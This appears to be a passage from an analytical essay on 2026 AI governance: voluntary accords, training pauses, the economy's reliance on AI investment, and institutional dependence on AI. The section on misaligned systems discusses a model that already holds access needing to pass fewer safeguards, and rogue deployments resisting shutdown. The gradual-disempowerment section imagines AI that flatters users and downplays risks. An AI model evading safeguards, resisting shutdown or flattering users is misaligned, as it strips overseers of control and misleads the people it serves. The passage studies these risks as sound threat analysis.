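According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. This four-month delay affected a release rather than a training run, but it was longer than any pause that followed the July attack. A company's own judgement of a model can evidently lead to more restraint than a public incident does.

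### What binds the developers

The White House accord is the nearest thing to a government response. The companies agreed to announce controls that would keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", wording that fits what happened to Hugging Face in July and suggests a connection. But President Trump and the six companies that signed the accord on September 29 made it voluntary, and the law provides no penalty for breaking it.

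On December 3, officials and the companies set deadlines for some of the AI accord's promises. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company is ignoring its own rules, but none of these deadlines requires a company to train more slowly.

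The accord resembles the government's approach before the incidents. In May the White House scrapped a draft order that would have required 90 days of testing before a model's release. On June 2 Trump signed a weaker order that asks companies to voluntarily submit models 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Further promises about safety followed the attack on Hugging Face, but the government still relied on companies to volunteer.

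State laws are binding, but they predate the events of July and so cannot count as a response to them. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York had finalised its RAISE Act by April 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law limits how fast a company may train its next model.

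Even a binding duty to publish a safety plan may change little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. He also says that companies have let in outside evaluators without giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

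Without an outside check, the public can't easily confirm a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author still believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk offers some assurance that the delay is real, but not that it will last long enough, since Anthropic decides when its security is good enough.

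OpenAI's September pause fits part of Soares's prediction. Eight days after stopping, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes such arguments as an aspiration, and it resumed training three days after publishing the paper. It was still working out during the pause what a restart should require. However, Soares's gloomier scenario did not allow for the company stopping.

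Both companies made further commitments on November 30. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. These proposals come closer to a plan than anything available in 2023, but for now each company would judge its own compliance.

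### Whether frontier development slowed

When one company pauses, its rivals determine how far the frontier slips:

*delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the lead over the nearest rival that carries on*

Suppose Anthropic leads by 30 days and pauses for 42. A rival reaches the same capability 30 days after Anthropic would have, so the pause delays the frontier by 30 days and leaves Anthropic 12 days behind. If Anthropic were already behind, its pause would not delay the frontier. The formula leaves out how rivals react. They might slow down because the leader has, or speed up because they see a chance to overtake it.

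Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause by the leader could delay progress at the frontier by almost six weeks or hardly at all. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are still running and will make up some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. If they stay there, their absence could slow the next model more than the pause itself.

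OpenAI's 11-day pause would cancel roughly the effect of a 10% rise in revenue, which by the earlier estimate lets a developer reach a given scale of training about 11 days sooner. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The pause would have even this small effect only if rivals stopped too.

Not all of the companies stopped releasing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a repost, so it is a weaker source than the companies' own announcements.

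These releases show that the companies kept competing, but they are weaker evidence about training, because much of the work on a model released in September or November was done months earlier. If developers trained more slowly in the autumn, the effect would show up in the models of 2027. Nobody can yet measure a slowdown in frontier development, and the known pauses are short enough that ordinary variation in release dates could hide them.

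Little of this restraint came from the commercial use of AI. OpenAI's two training pauses followed failures in its own tests and training. Anthropic responded to the extortion campaign of 2025 by banning accounts and adding safeguards. The closest example of commercial use leading to restraint is Anthropic's decision in November to hold back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Experience with customers probably influenced that decision, but the decision restricts who can use the models and leaves Anthropic free to train stronger ones.

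## Why economic reliance makes AI harder to slow

The training pauses of 2026 were short, and each company decided on its own pause. A government seeking a longer, industry-wide pause would have to accept weaker growth, lower share prices and unpaid debts, and these losses increase as AI takes up more of the economy. This economic reliance is part of the dependence effect. People also come to depend on AI when they let it take over skills and decisions, but the financial losses could deter a government from slowing AI even if nobody needed it at work.

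### Who would lose from a slowdown

By autumn 2026, US spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year. The economist Furman (2026) puts this at about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. That share is already larger than the telecoms boom reached in the late 1990s.

Builders have become more reliant on data-centre work because other work has declined. Excluding data centres and power, spending on non-residential buildings such as offices, factories and warehouses fell by 13% in a year after adjusting for costs. A construction firm that has lost its factory contracts would be hurt more if data-centre construction stopped too.

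Equipment makers have gained even more. Nvidia's annual revenue was about $27 billion four years ago, and analysts expect $410 billion for the year ending in January, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Vertiv, which makes cooling and power systems, has more than doubled its revenue since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These companies have an obvious reason to lobby against a slowdown, because they would lose a large part of their sales at once. The benefit of a lower existential risk would be spread over everyone alive and many people not yet born, few of whom will lobby for a slowdown.

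Shareholders are a much larger group. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by 93% between ChatGPT's release and September 2026. Twenty companies, most of them closely tied to AI, produced nearly three-quarters of that gain. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the rise in the value of all US public companies to seven companies that supply or finance the AI build-out. People spend more when their shares go up, so a fall in share prices would also hurt shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI.

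Debt spreads the possible losses further. International Business Times UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech* reports that Barclays counts about $680 billion of AI-related credit and estimates that it makes up roughly 13% of the risk in investment-grade debt, meaning bonds from borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe. The bank's measure gives more weight to bonds that run for longer and pay more interest than government debt, because their prices can fall furthest. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the largest data-centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024.

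Some of this debt ends up in pensions. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that financiers are repackaging speculative data-centre loans and selling them to pension funds, retirement accounts and university endowments. It compares this with the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 crash. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), is more cautious. It notes that pension funds and insurers have moved more money into assets they can't sell quickly, and that some hold private loans. A retired teacher could therefore lose money in an AI slowdown without having chosen to invest in AI.

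The IMF's warnings about the AI boom grew stronger within a year as borrowing increased. In October 2025 its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that investors were funding the boom mainly with their own money, so a fall in prices would not necessarily spread through the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) noted that AI companies increasingly relied on circular deals, but still said an AI slowdown would likely have a modest effect on financial stability. By October it listed an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks to financial stability.

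It had by then examined 14 of these deals, in which investors put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into AI companies in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future sales. If a company fails to pay, its investor loses expected sales and part of the value of its stake, and the debt becomes riskier. Investors are also borrowing more to buy AI shares. In July the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on AI investments it had bought largely with debt. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the October warning.

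If the United States decided to slow AI down, countries that had no say in the decision would lose jobs too. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* reports that Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand partly because they supply AI hardware.

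### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

Estimates of how much AI contributes to US economic growth vary widely. Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI-related investment accounted for half of the roughly 2% growth in GDP over the past year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that it added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). The bank Wells Fargo attributes about a quarter of growth to AI (Marketplace, *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A*, 2026), and the research firm Capital Economics estimates a contribution of 0.3 points a year (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*).

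Imports explain much of the difference. Suppose an American company buys a $100 chip from Taiwan. Statisticians add $100 to GDP as investment and subtract $100 as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing. Counting only the investment makes AI look like a powerful source of growth, while counting only the import makes it look like a drag. Analysts at the Russian firm Eyler counted only the imports when they calculated that AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, as reported in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*.

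| Estimate by | AI's contribution to US growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (Slok) | About 1.3 points | AI-related investment |
| Bloomberg Economics | About 1 point | AI-related investment |
| Wells Fargo | About 0.5 points | AI spending, allowing for imports |
| Capital Economics | About 0.3 points | AI investment |
| Eyler | About −1.5 points in one quarter | Imported equipment only |

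Furman counts both sides. He estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026, and assumes that 75% of it went on imports. That leaves:

*effect on GDP ≈ extra spending × share produced at home = 1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%*

He gets a similar result from a model that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses. The model also accounts for the Fed raising interest rates when AI spending pushes up demand, and for higher rates holding back house-building and other investment. Adding the stock market boom doubles the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

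These effects built up over more than two years, so Furman's figures imply that the build-out added an average of only about 0.15 points a year to growth, or 0.3 points with share prices included. The entire rise in spending since mid-2024 comes to 1.3% of GDP, so an estimate of a full point in one year presumably includes a lot of imported equipment or covers more kinds of investment, such as software.

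Furman's approach is the most useful for judging how much a slowdown would hurt the economy, because an American company that stops buying Taiwanese chips puts few Americans out of work. He warns that his approach is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Still, a president who hears that AI provides half of all growth may be more afraid of slowing it than the economics justifies.

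### What stopping would cost

| What happens | Estimated cost | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending falls by 10% in a year | About 0.1 points of US growth | Capital Economics |
| The build-out ends and AI share gains disappear | About 0.5 points of US growth the next year and 0.25 the year after | Furman |
| The S&P 500 falls by 20% | About 1% of US GDP | Capital Economics |
| AI investment falls sharply and asset prices follow | 1.8% of US output and 1.1% of global output by 2028 | IMF |

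The IMF's figures come from a scenario in which AI disappoints investors (*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt*, 2026). For the United States, 1.8% of output is about $600 billion a year. An IMF official still considered a global recession unlikely in that scenario, and neither Furman nor Capital Economics expects a US recession in their own scenarios. The country could survive a cost of that size, though it would be large for a government facing an election.

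Furman's simulations also suggest that stopping the build-out in 2028 would cost more than twice as much as stopping it in 2026, even without a fall in share prices. In his model, ending a boom hurts the economy roughly as much as starting it helped. If spending above trend keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the build-out would be raising GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028, compared with 0.3% now.

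Slowing down costs much less than stopping. Spending is due to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend at the end of 2026. If it levelled off there, the build-out would be raising GDP by 0.45% at the end of 2028. Compared with continued growth, this would cost about a quarter of a percent of GDP, again leaving out share prices. The builders would keep their present work but lose the increase they had hoped for.

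Share prices make a gradual slowdown harder to arrange because they respond to expectations. If investors concluded today that AI profits would arrive five years late, prices would fall today, before any data centres went unbuilt. Capital Economics estimates that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 percentage points to US growth this year by encouraging people to spend. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn that gain into a loss of the same size, and the 1% in the table is the difference between the two.

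A slowdown would also help some people. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI investment has raised prices enough to affect the overall inflation rate. With less demand for chips, electricity and builders, inflation would ease and the Fed could lower interest rates, which would help house-builders and anyone with a loan. But investors would know that the slowdown had caused their losses, while the people it helped would probably not realize why they were better off.

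### How markets and governments reacted in September

Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace tested this reliance. An index of American chip companies had doubled between January and its peak on June 22. NDTV reports that the debate over slowing down helped end a tentative recovery, when the index was 19% below that peak. It was still about 60% higher than at the start of the year.

The slowdown calls can't explain the whole 19%. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had already fallen 11% between early June and late July. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt had also recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007, which makes borrowing for data centres more expensive. And two months after Amodei's essay, investors paid more than the planned price for shares in his company, Anthropic. They may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or expected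 Anthropic to make money even if it did.

Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, explained why investors might worry. If AI development slows, he said, spending on data centres probably will too, and that would "reset the profit expectations for the entire ecosystem". However, investors were reacting to a proposal, so their reaction in September is weak evidence of how far prices would fall if a government imposed a slowdown.

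President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in a social media post, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". China rejected it too. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

Neither statement mentions growth, jobs or share prices. Trump's objection is about rivalry. Guo's is harder to classify, since he complained about rivalry itself and presented China as the defender of international cooperation. If we take both governments at their word, they would have rejected the idea even if AI had been a tiny industry, so economic reliance explains little of what happened.

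Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, though. Trump has made AI central to his economic programme, and refusing to slow AI is easier to defend by pointing to China than to Nvidia's share price. The two motives also overlap, because a government that fears a rival wants a strong economy partly to compete with it.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose rivalry alone gives a government an 80% chance of refusing a slowdown, and economic reliance alone would give it a 40% chance. If the two work independently, the chance that it refuses is:

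*1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88*

Reliance then adds only 8 percentage points, because the government would probably have refused anyway. If the United States and China reached an agreement that each could verify, and the rivalry motive disappeared, reliance would raise the chance of refusal from zero to 40%. Reliance may therefore matter less today than it appears to, but much more once an international agreement is within reach. The clearest sign of how much the economy matters would be whether Washington still objected after Beijing had agreed to slow down.

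### Reliance on investment and reliance on services

Almost all the reliance measured so far is on continued investment, much of which investors justify by expecting stronger models. Firms and individuals can also rely on services from existing models. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes needs that model to keep working, but it doesn't need OpenAI to train a better one.

| | Reliance on investment | Reliance on current services |
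|---|---|---|
| Who relies on AI | Builders, suppliers, shareholders and lenders | People and organisations that use it |
| Effect of a slower frontier | Lower profits and share prices | Existing models keep working |
| Effect of withdrawing a model | Losses mainly through lost sales | Work stops until users find a replacement |
| Extent in 2026 | Large | Small for most firms |

Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, and its effects on employment and productivity appear small so far. Slok finds no clear financial benefit from AI at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 outside the seven technology giants, and the profit margins of those 493 have stayed at about 10%. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, said businesses do very little that requires frontier models. If these assessments are right, most users would hardly notice if frontier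 models improved more slowly.

The economy has therefore come to rely on AI investment before relying on AI itself. This makes frontier development harder to slow, because slowing it would directly threaten that investment. But withdrawing a dangerous model in an emergency would still disrupt relatively little work. That will change if use keeps spreading.

If developers trained less, they could rent the spare computing power to people who use existing models. But research takes roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power, according to estimates from its accounts, so a frontier developer would need about three times as many paying users to use that capacity. Cloud companies would find this easier because they have many other customers.

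Faster application directly increases reliance on AI services, but its effect on investment is less obvious. Strong sales encourage companies to build more, which raises the amount at stake, but they also give investors a source of profit that doesn't depend on the next model. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify present spending, which he thought very unlikely. The more of that revenue companies can earn from existing models, the less a slowdown in frontier development threatens those who paid for the data centres.

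Companies that build applications are therefore responsible for only part of the economy's reliance on AI investment, since investors would probably have funded many of these data centres even if there had been fewer applications to sell.

### Whether governments can act anyway

Governments have shut down industries that their economies depended on. The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, the largest in Europe, earned the Dutch state hundreds of billions of euros and supplied much of the country's heating. Extraction also caused earthquakes that damaged homes. After a strong earthquake in 2012, the government gradually cut production, decided in 2018 to end it, and stopped regular extraction in October 2023.

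The Dutch reliance on gas probably delayed the closure but did not prevent it. Production rose in 2013, the year after the earthquake, and the government took another ten years to end it. AI developers release several generations of models in much less time. Slowing AI before a catastrophe would also be harder because a government would have no visible damage to respond to and would fear that a rival country would gain a dangerous lead. The Dutch could see the cracks in their walls, and they had no such fear about gas.

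A more direct example comes from the United States, where states and towns are increasingly blocking the construction of data centres despite the growth they bring. According to CBS News, economists and investors expect the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections to make construction slower and more expensive, but not to stop it. Some politicians want a moratorium, and others want only moderate limits. Voters who dislike a data centre next door can evidently outweigh the people who profit from it. But they object to the buildings rather than to stronger models, and a developer that can't build in one state may build in another.

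Reliance on investment could also slow AI, because a crash would slow frontier work without a government order. The IMF expects a sharp fall in valuations to reduce investment in technology and tighten credit around the world. However, developers could keep training for some years on hardware already under contract.

A crash might slow capabilities less than it slowed spending. In its October report, the IMF pointed to growing evidence that "AI capabilities can be delivered at lower investment levels" (quoted in Global News, *IMF warns about major economic risks*). If so, cheaper methods could cause the crash by making expensive data centres look unnecessary, and also allow progress to continue after it. Companies short of money might also cut safety research before work on products they can sell.

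Fear of a crash gives governments another reason not to slow AI on purpose. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room than in the past to support their economies after a shock. But after a crash, investors would already have taken their losses, so a limit on frontier training would cost them much less than at the peak. Governments might then impose one, or they might subsidise AI companies to revive growth.

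## What happens when people and institutions hand work to AI

Organisations that could manage without AI today may not be able to later if they keep handing over tasks and losing the people who used to do them. The more they hand over, the more power AI systems hold and the harder it is for people to take that power back.

### How delegation becomes dependence

Suppose an insurance company with 200 claims assessors starts by giving an AI agent the simplest claims and having staff check the results. The checks turn up few mistakes, so the company checks less and lets the agent decide more. After a year the assessors rarely work through a difficult claim from start to finish, and they are getting slower at it. When some leave, the company doesn't replace them. It also stops hiring juniors, so nobody is learning the job.

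Other parts of the business then adjust to the agent's speed. The company promises customers a decision within ten minutes, and hospitals start sending it bills in volumes no human team could process. By the third year only 20 assessors remain. The company could have switched the agent off in the first month with some overtime, but doing so now would mean recruiting and training 180 people while thousands of customers waited for their money.

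Institutions can become dependent on AI without anyone deciding that they should, because each step saves money. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can push institutions to rely on AI decision-makers without anyone intending harm. Relying on one AI system can also lead to relying on another. If an agent's work and records become too complicated for people to check, a company needs a second AI system to audit the first. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned of the same process on a larger scale, a "gradual slide into dependence" that could end with AI doing nearly all intellectual work and eventually physical work too.

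Large computer outages give some idea of what suddenly losing AI would be like, although the best-known recent one did not involve AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover. Losing an AI model could be harder to recover from, because these organisations still employed people who knew the work and only had to restore the same software, whereas a government that withdrew a dangerous model might never allow it back.

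Customers who had planned ahead reportedly coped well when Anthropic switched off its top models in 2026. A second supplier is a good defence if one company's service fails, but it would help less if a government had to withdraw every model above a certain strength because they shared a dangerous flaw. Customers could then carry on only if their systems still worked with weaker models or with people.

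### Whether people lose skills they stop using

In the most discussed field study of skill loss, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed, also without AI, in the three months after.

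*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

*Brainrot* (2026) treats this as evidence that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability, but the study can't establish that. It compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly,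 which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial also found that this class of AI did not improve detection, so it is unclear why doctors would have come to rely on it.

Beginners may even benefit from learning with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) assessed six doctors working independently after their training and found that learning with AI had improved the quality of their colonoscopies. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference.

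Experiments on learning with AI also show mixed results. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that AI assistance reduced people's persistence and hurt their performance when they worked without it, and a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. The design of the tool may explain much of the difference, since people have less to practise when an assistant gives them the answer than when they use a tutor built around research on teaching. *Brainrot* cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers as one sign that relying on AI can hinder learning a new skill.

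People can often recover a skill that has faded through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes such fading as the easiest AI-related skill problem to notice and, in principle, to fix, because resuming practice should restore the skill. That works only for people who once had the skill. The insurance company's retired assessors could come back and refresh their knowledge, but the juniors it never hired would have to learn the work from scratch.

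None of these studies tests whether society could switch off a dangerous model. Even if AI caused the whole six-point fall in Poland, the hospitals could withdraw the tool tomorrow. Doctors would miss more growths, but the procedures would go on. In an emergency, people only need to do essential work well enough, and an organisation whose staff are out of practice can manage that far more easily than one with hardly any staff.

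### Why users may adopt more than is good for society

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models why firms and workers might use more AI than is best for everyone. The model follows adaptive capacity, meaning people's ability to diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploration, which includes searching for answers, testing them and correcting their own mistakes. When AI supplies the answer first, they explore less. With the numbers in Battu's illustration, the model is:

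*exploration = 0.85 − 0.6 × AI use*

*growth of capacity = 4 × exploration × capacity² × (1 − capacity) − (1 − exploration) × capacity*

AI use also ranges from 0 to 1. The squared term makes capacity harder to rebuild when little remains, because mentors and working routines have gone too. When AI use is below about 0.58, a capable workforce settles at a lower but stable level of capacity. Above that, capacity falls towards zero, and it may not recover even if people later stop using AI.

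Users get an immediate benefit from AI, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. Users and society both value adaptive capacity as well, but Battu gives it a weight of 0.035 for users and 0.58 for society:

*value = immediate benefit + weight × capacity²*

These formulas give the following results.

| AI use | Long-run capacity | Value to users | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
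| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Society benefits most when AI use is about 0.47, but users benefit most at the maximum of 1. When use passes the tipping point, rising from 0.58 to 0.60, the value to society drops from 1.12 to 0.96. Users barely notice because the value to them stays about the same.

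Battu chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The excess follows from the assumption that users value the capacity to work without AI less than society does. This assumption seems reasonable because a firm that maintains this capacity in its staff bears the whole cost, but the staff may leave for a competitor, and nobody pays the firm for making it easier to withdraw a dangerous model.

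The model is a poor argument for avoiding AI altogether, since in it full use is worth about twice as much to society as no use. But if society's weight on capacity were twice as large, no use would be slightly better than full use. A society that might one day have to switch off AI to survive has reason to give capacity a large weight. Tool design also matters, because a system that asks for the user's own diagnosis first, or offers competing explanations to test, can increase exploration, and more use would then build capacity.

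### When a misaligned system already holds power

Depending on an AI system is most obviously dangerous when the system is misaligned. A misaligned model that only answers questions has to gain access to money, computers or weapons before it can do catastrophic harm. One that already runs payments, manages a power grid or advises military commanders starts with some of that access.

Each step such a model can skip removes a chance to catch it. Suppose a model must get past four independent safeguards and has a 50% chance of passing each. It would succeed about 6% of the time. If people had already given it the access that two of those safeguards protect, it would succeed 25% of the time.

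Handing work to AI would also make a rogue deployment harder to stop. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could not have kept a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. Such an effort requires people who understand the company's systems and a company that can operate without the agents. If agents ran most of the company's security and daily operations, both conditions might fail. Using copies of the same model as auditors would not solve this, because they could share its faults.

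Permissions given to a weak model can also pass to a stronger one. The insurance company let its first agent make payments because it had proved reliable and could do little damage. When the supplier releases a new model, the company may be able to upgrade by changing a single setting, and the new model gets all the old one's permissions. Applied work has then given access to a model that frontier work has made capable of abusing it. Retesting the agent before each upgrade would reduce this risk, but it would also use up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

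### Whether institutions would still serve people

AI might contribute to an existential catastrophe even while doing what its users ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
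2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already gains from harming people, AI will help it do so more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against the laws that protect them.
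6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to feed themselves, and they can't reverse the change.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much this dependence protects us because we have never lived without it.

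Some writers offer oil-rich states as a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Strong institutions may withstand the change if they are in place before the money arrives.

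Competition could push organisations to keep handing work to AI even if they foresee the consequences. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to a faster one that doesn't. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If these teams' work departs from human values, the economy could start to drift from those values before any AI system competes with people on its own.

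Obvious remedies can create new problems. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income so that nobody has to starve, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, disputes its economic argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and other assets that AI works with, and they would receive the income. Even if AI systems earned wages, the systems are easy to copy, so competition could drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials. The critic thinks scenarios in which AI is aligned but every human loses power are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe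 caused by misaligned AI.

If this objection is right, different people would hold the power, but much of the danger would remain. Permanent rule by a few hundred people could be an existential catastrophe, because it could drastically limit everyone else's prospects. Ownership may also protect people less than the critic assumes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders who cannot follow what a company's AI managers are doing may not control the company they own.

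The critic also sketches a version of the scenario that seemed more convincing. About 20 frontier developers compete across several countries, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so the firms that supply it grow. People gradually come to accept AI systems pursuing goals of their own. In this version, applied companies do much of the damage just by selling what their customers want.

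Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out opposition that could slow or reverse the trend. People respond to what they expect from a technology as well as what it has already done. The local campaigns against American data centres fit this view, since AI has so far had little measurable effect on employment. But Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

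However, resistance works best while institutions still need people. A strike has little force against an employer that needs no workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the second step, protest becomes less effective as automation increases, so people would have to object before most of the harm was visible. The critic's hope that society can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges has the same weakness.

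Dependence on AI does not have to end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues describe how both could happen and call the risk substantial, but they do not estimate how likely it is. Their case that human labour gives people bargaining power is much stronger than their case that everyone would lose that power for good.

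### How much work organisations have handed over

Few organisations have handed enough work to AI for any of this to have gone far. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.8% said yes in late April 2026. By July the share was about 22%. Before November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and 10% said yes in October 2025. Comparing the old figures with the new ones therefore exaggerates the growth.

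Yu and colleagues also measured how deeply large companies use AI. They collected the paragraphs that mention AI in the annual filings of S&P 500 companies and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rate each company from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% received the top rating, meaning AI was a core part of the business. Another 10% used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Companies cannot legally make materially false statements in these filings, but they still choose what to emphasise.

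Some surveys give much higher figures because they ask different organisations and count lighter use. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that 88% of the organisations it covered used AI in at least one business function in 2025, as The National reports. Yet agent use was in single digits in almost every function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research. These figures may understate agent use today, because coding agents in particular have spread quickly since then.

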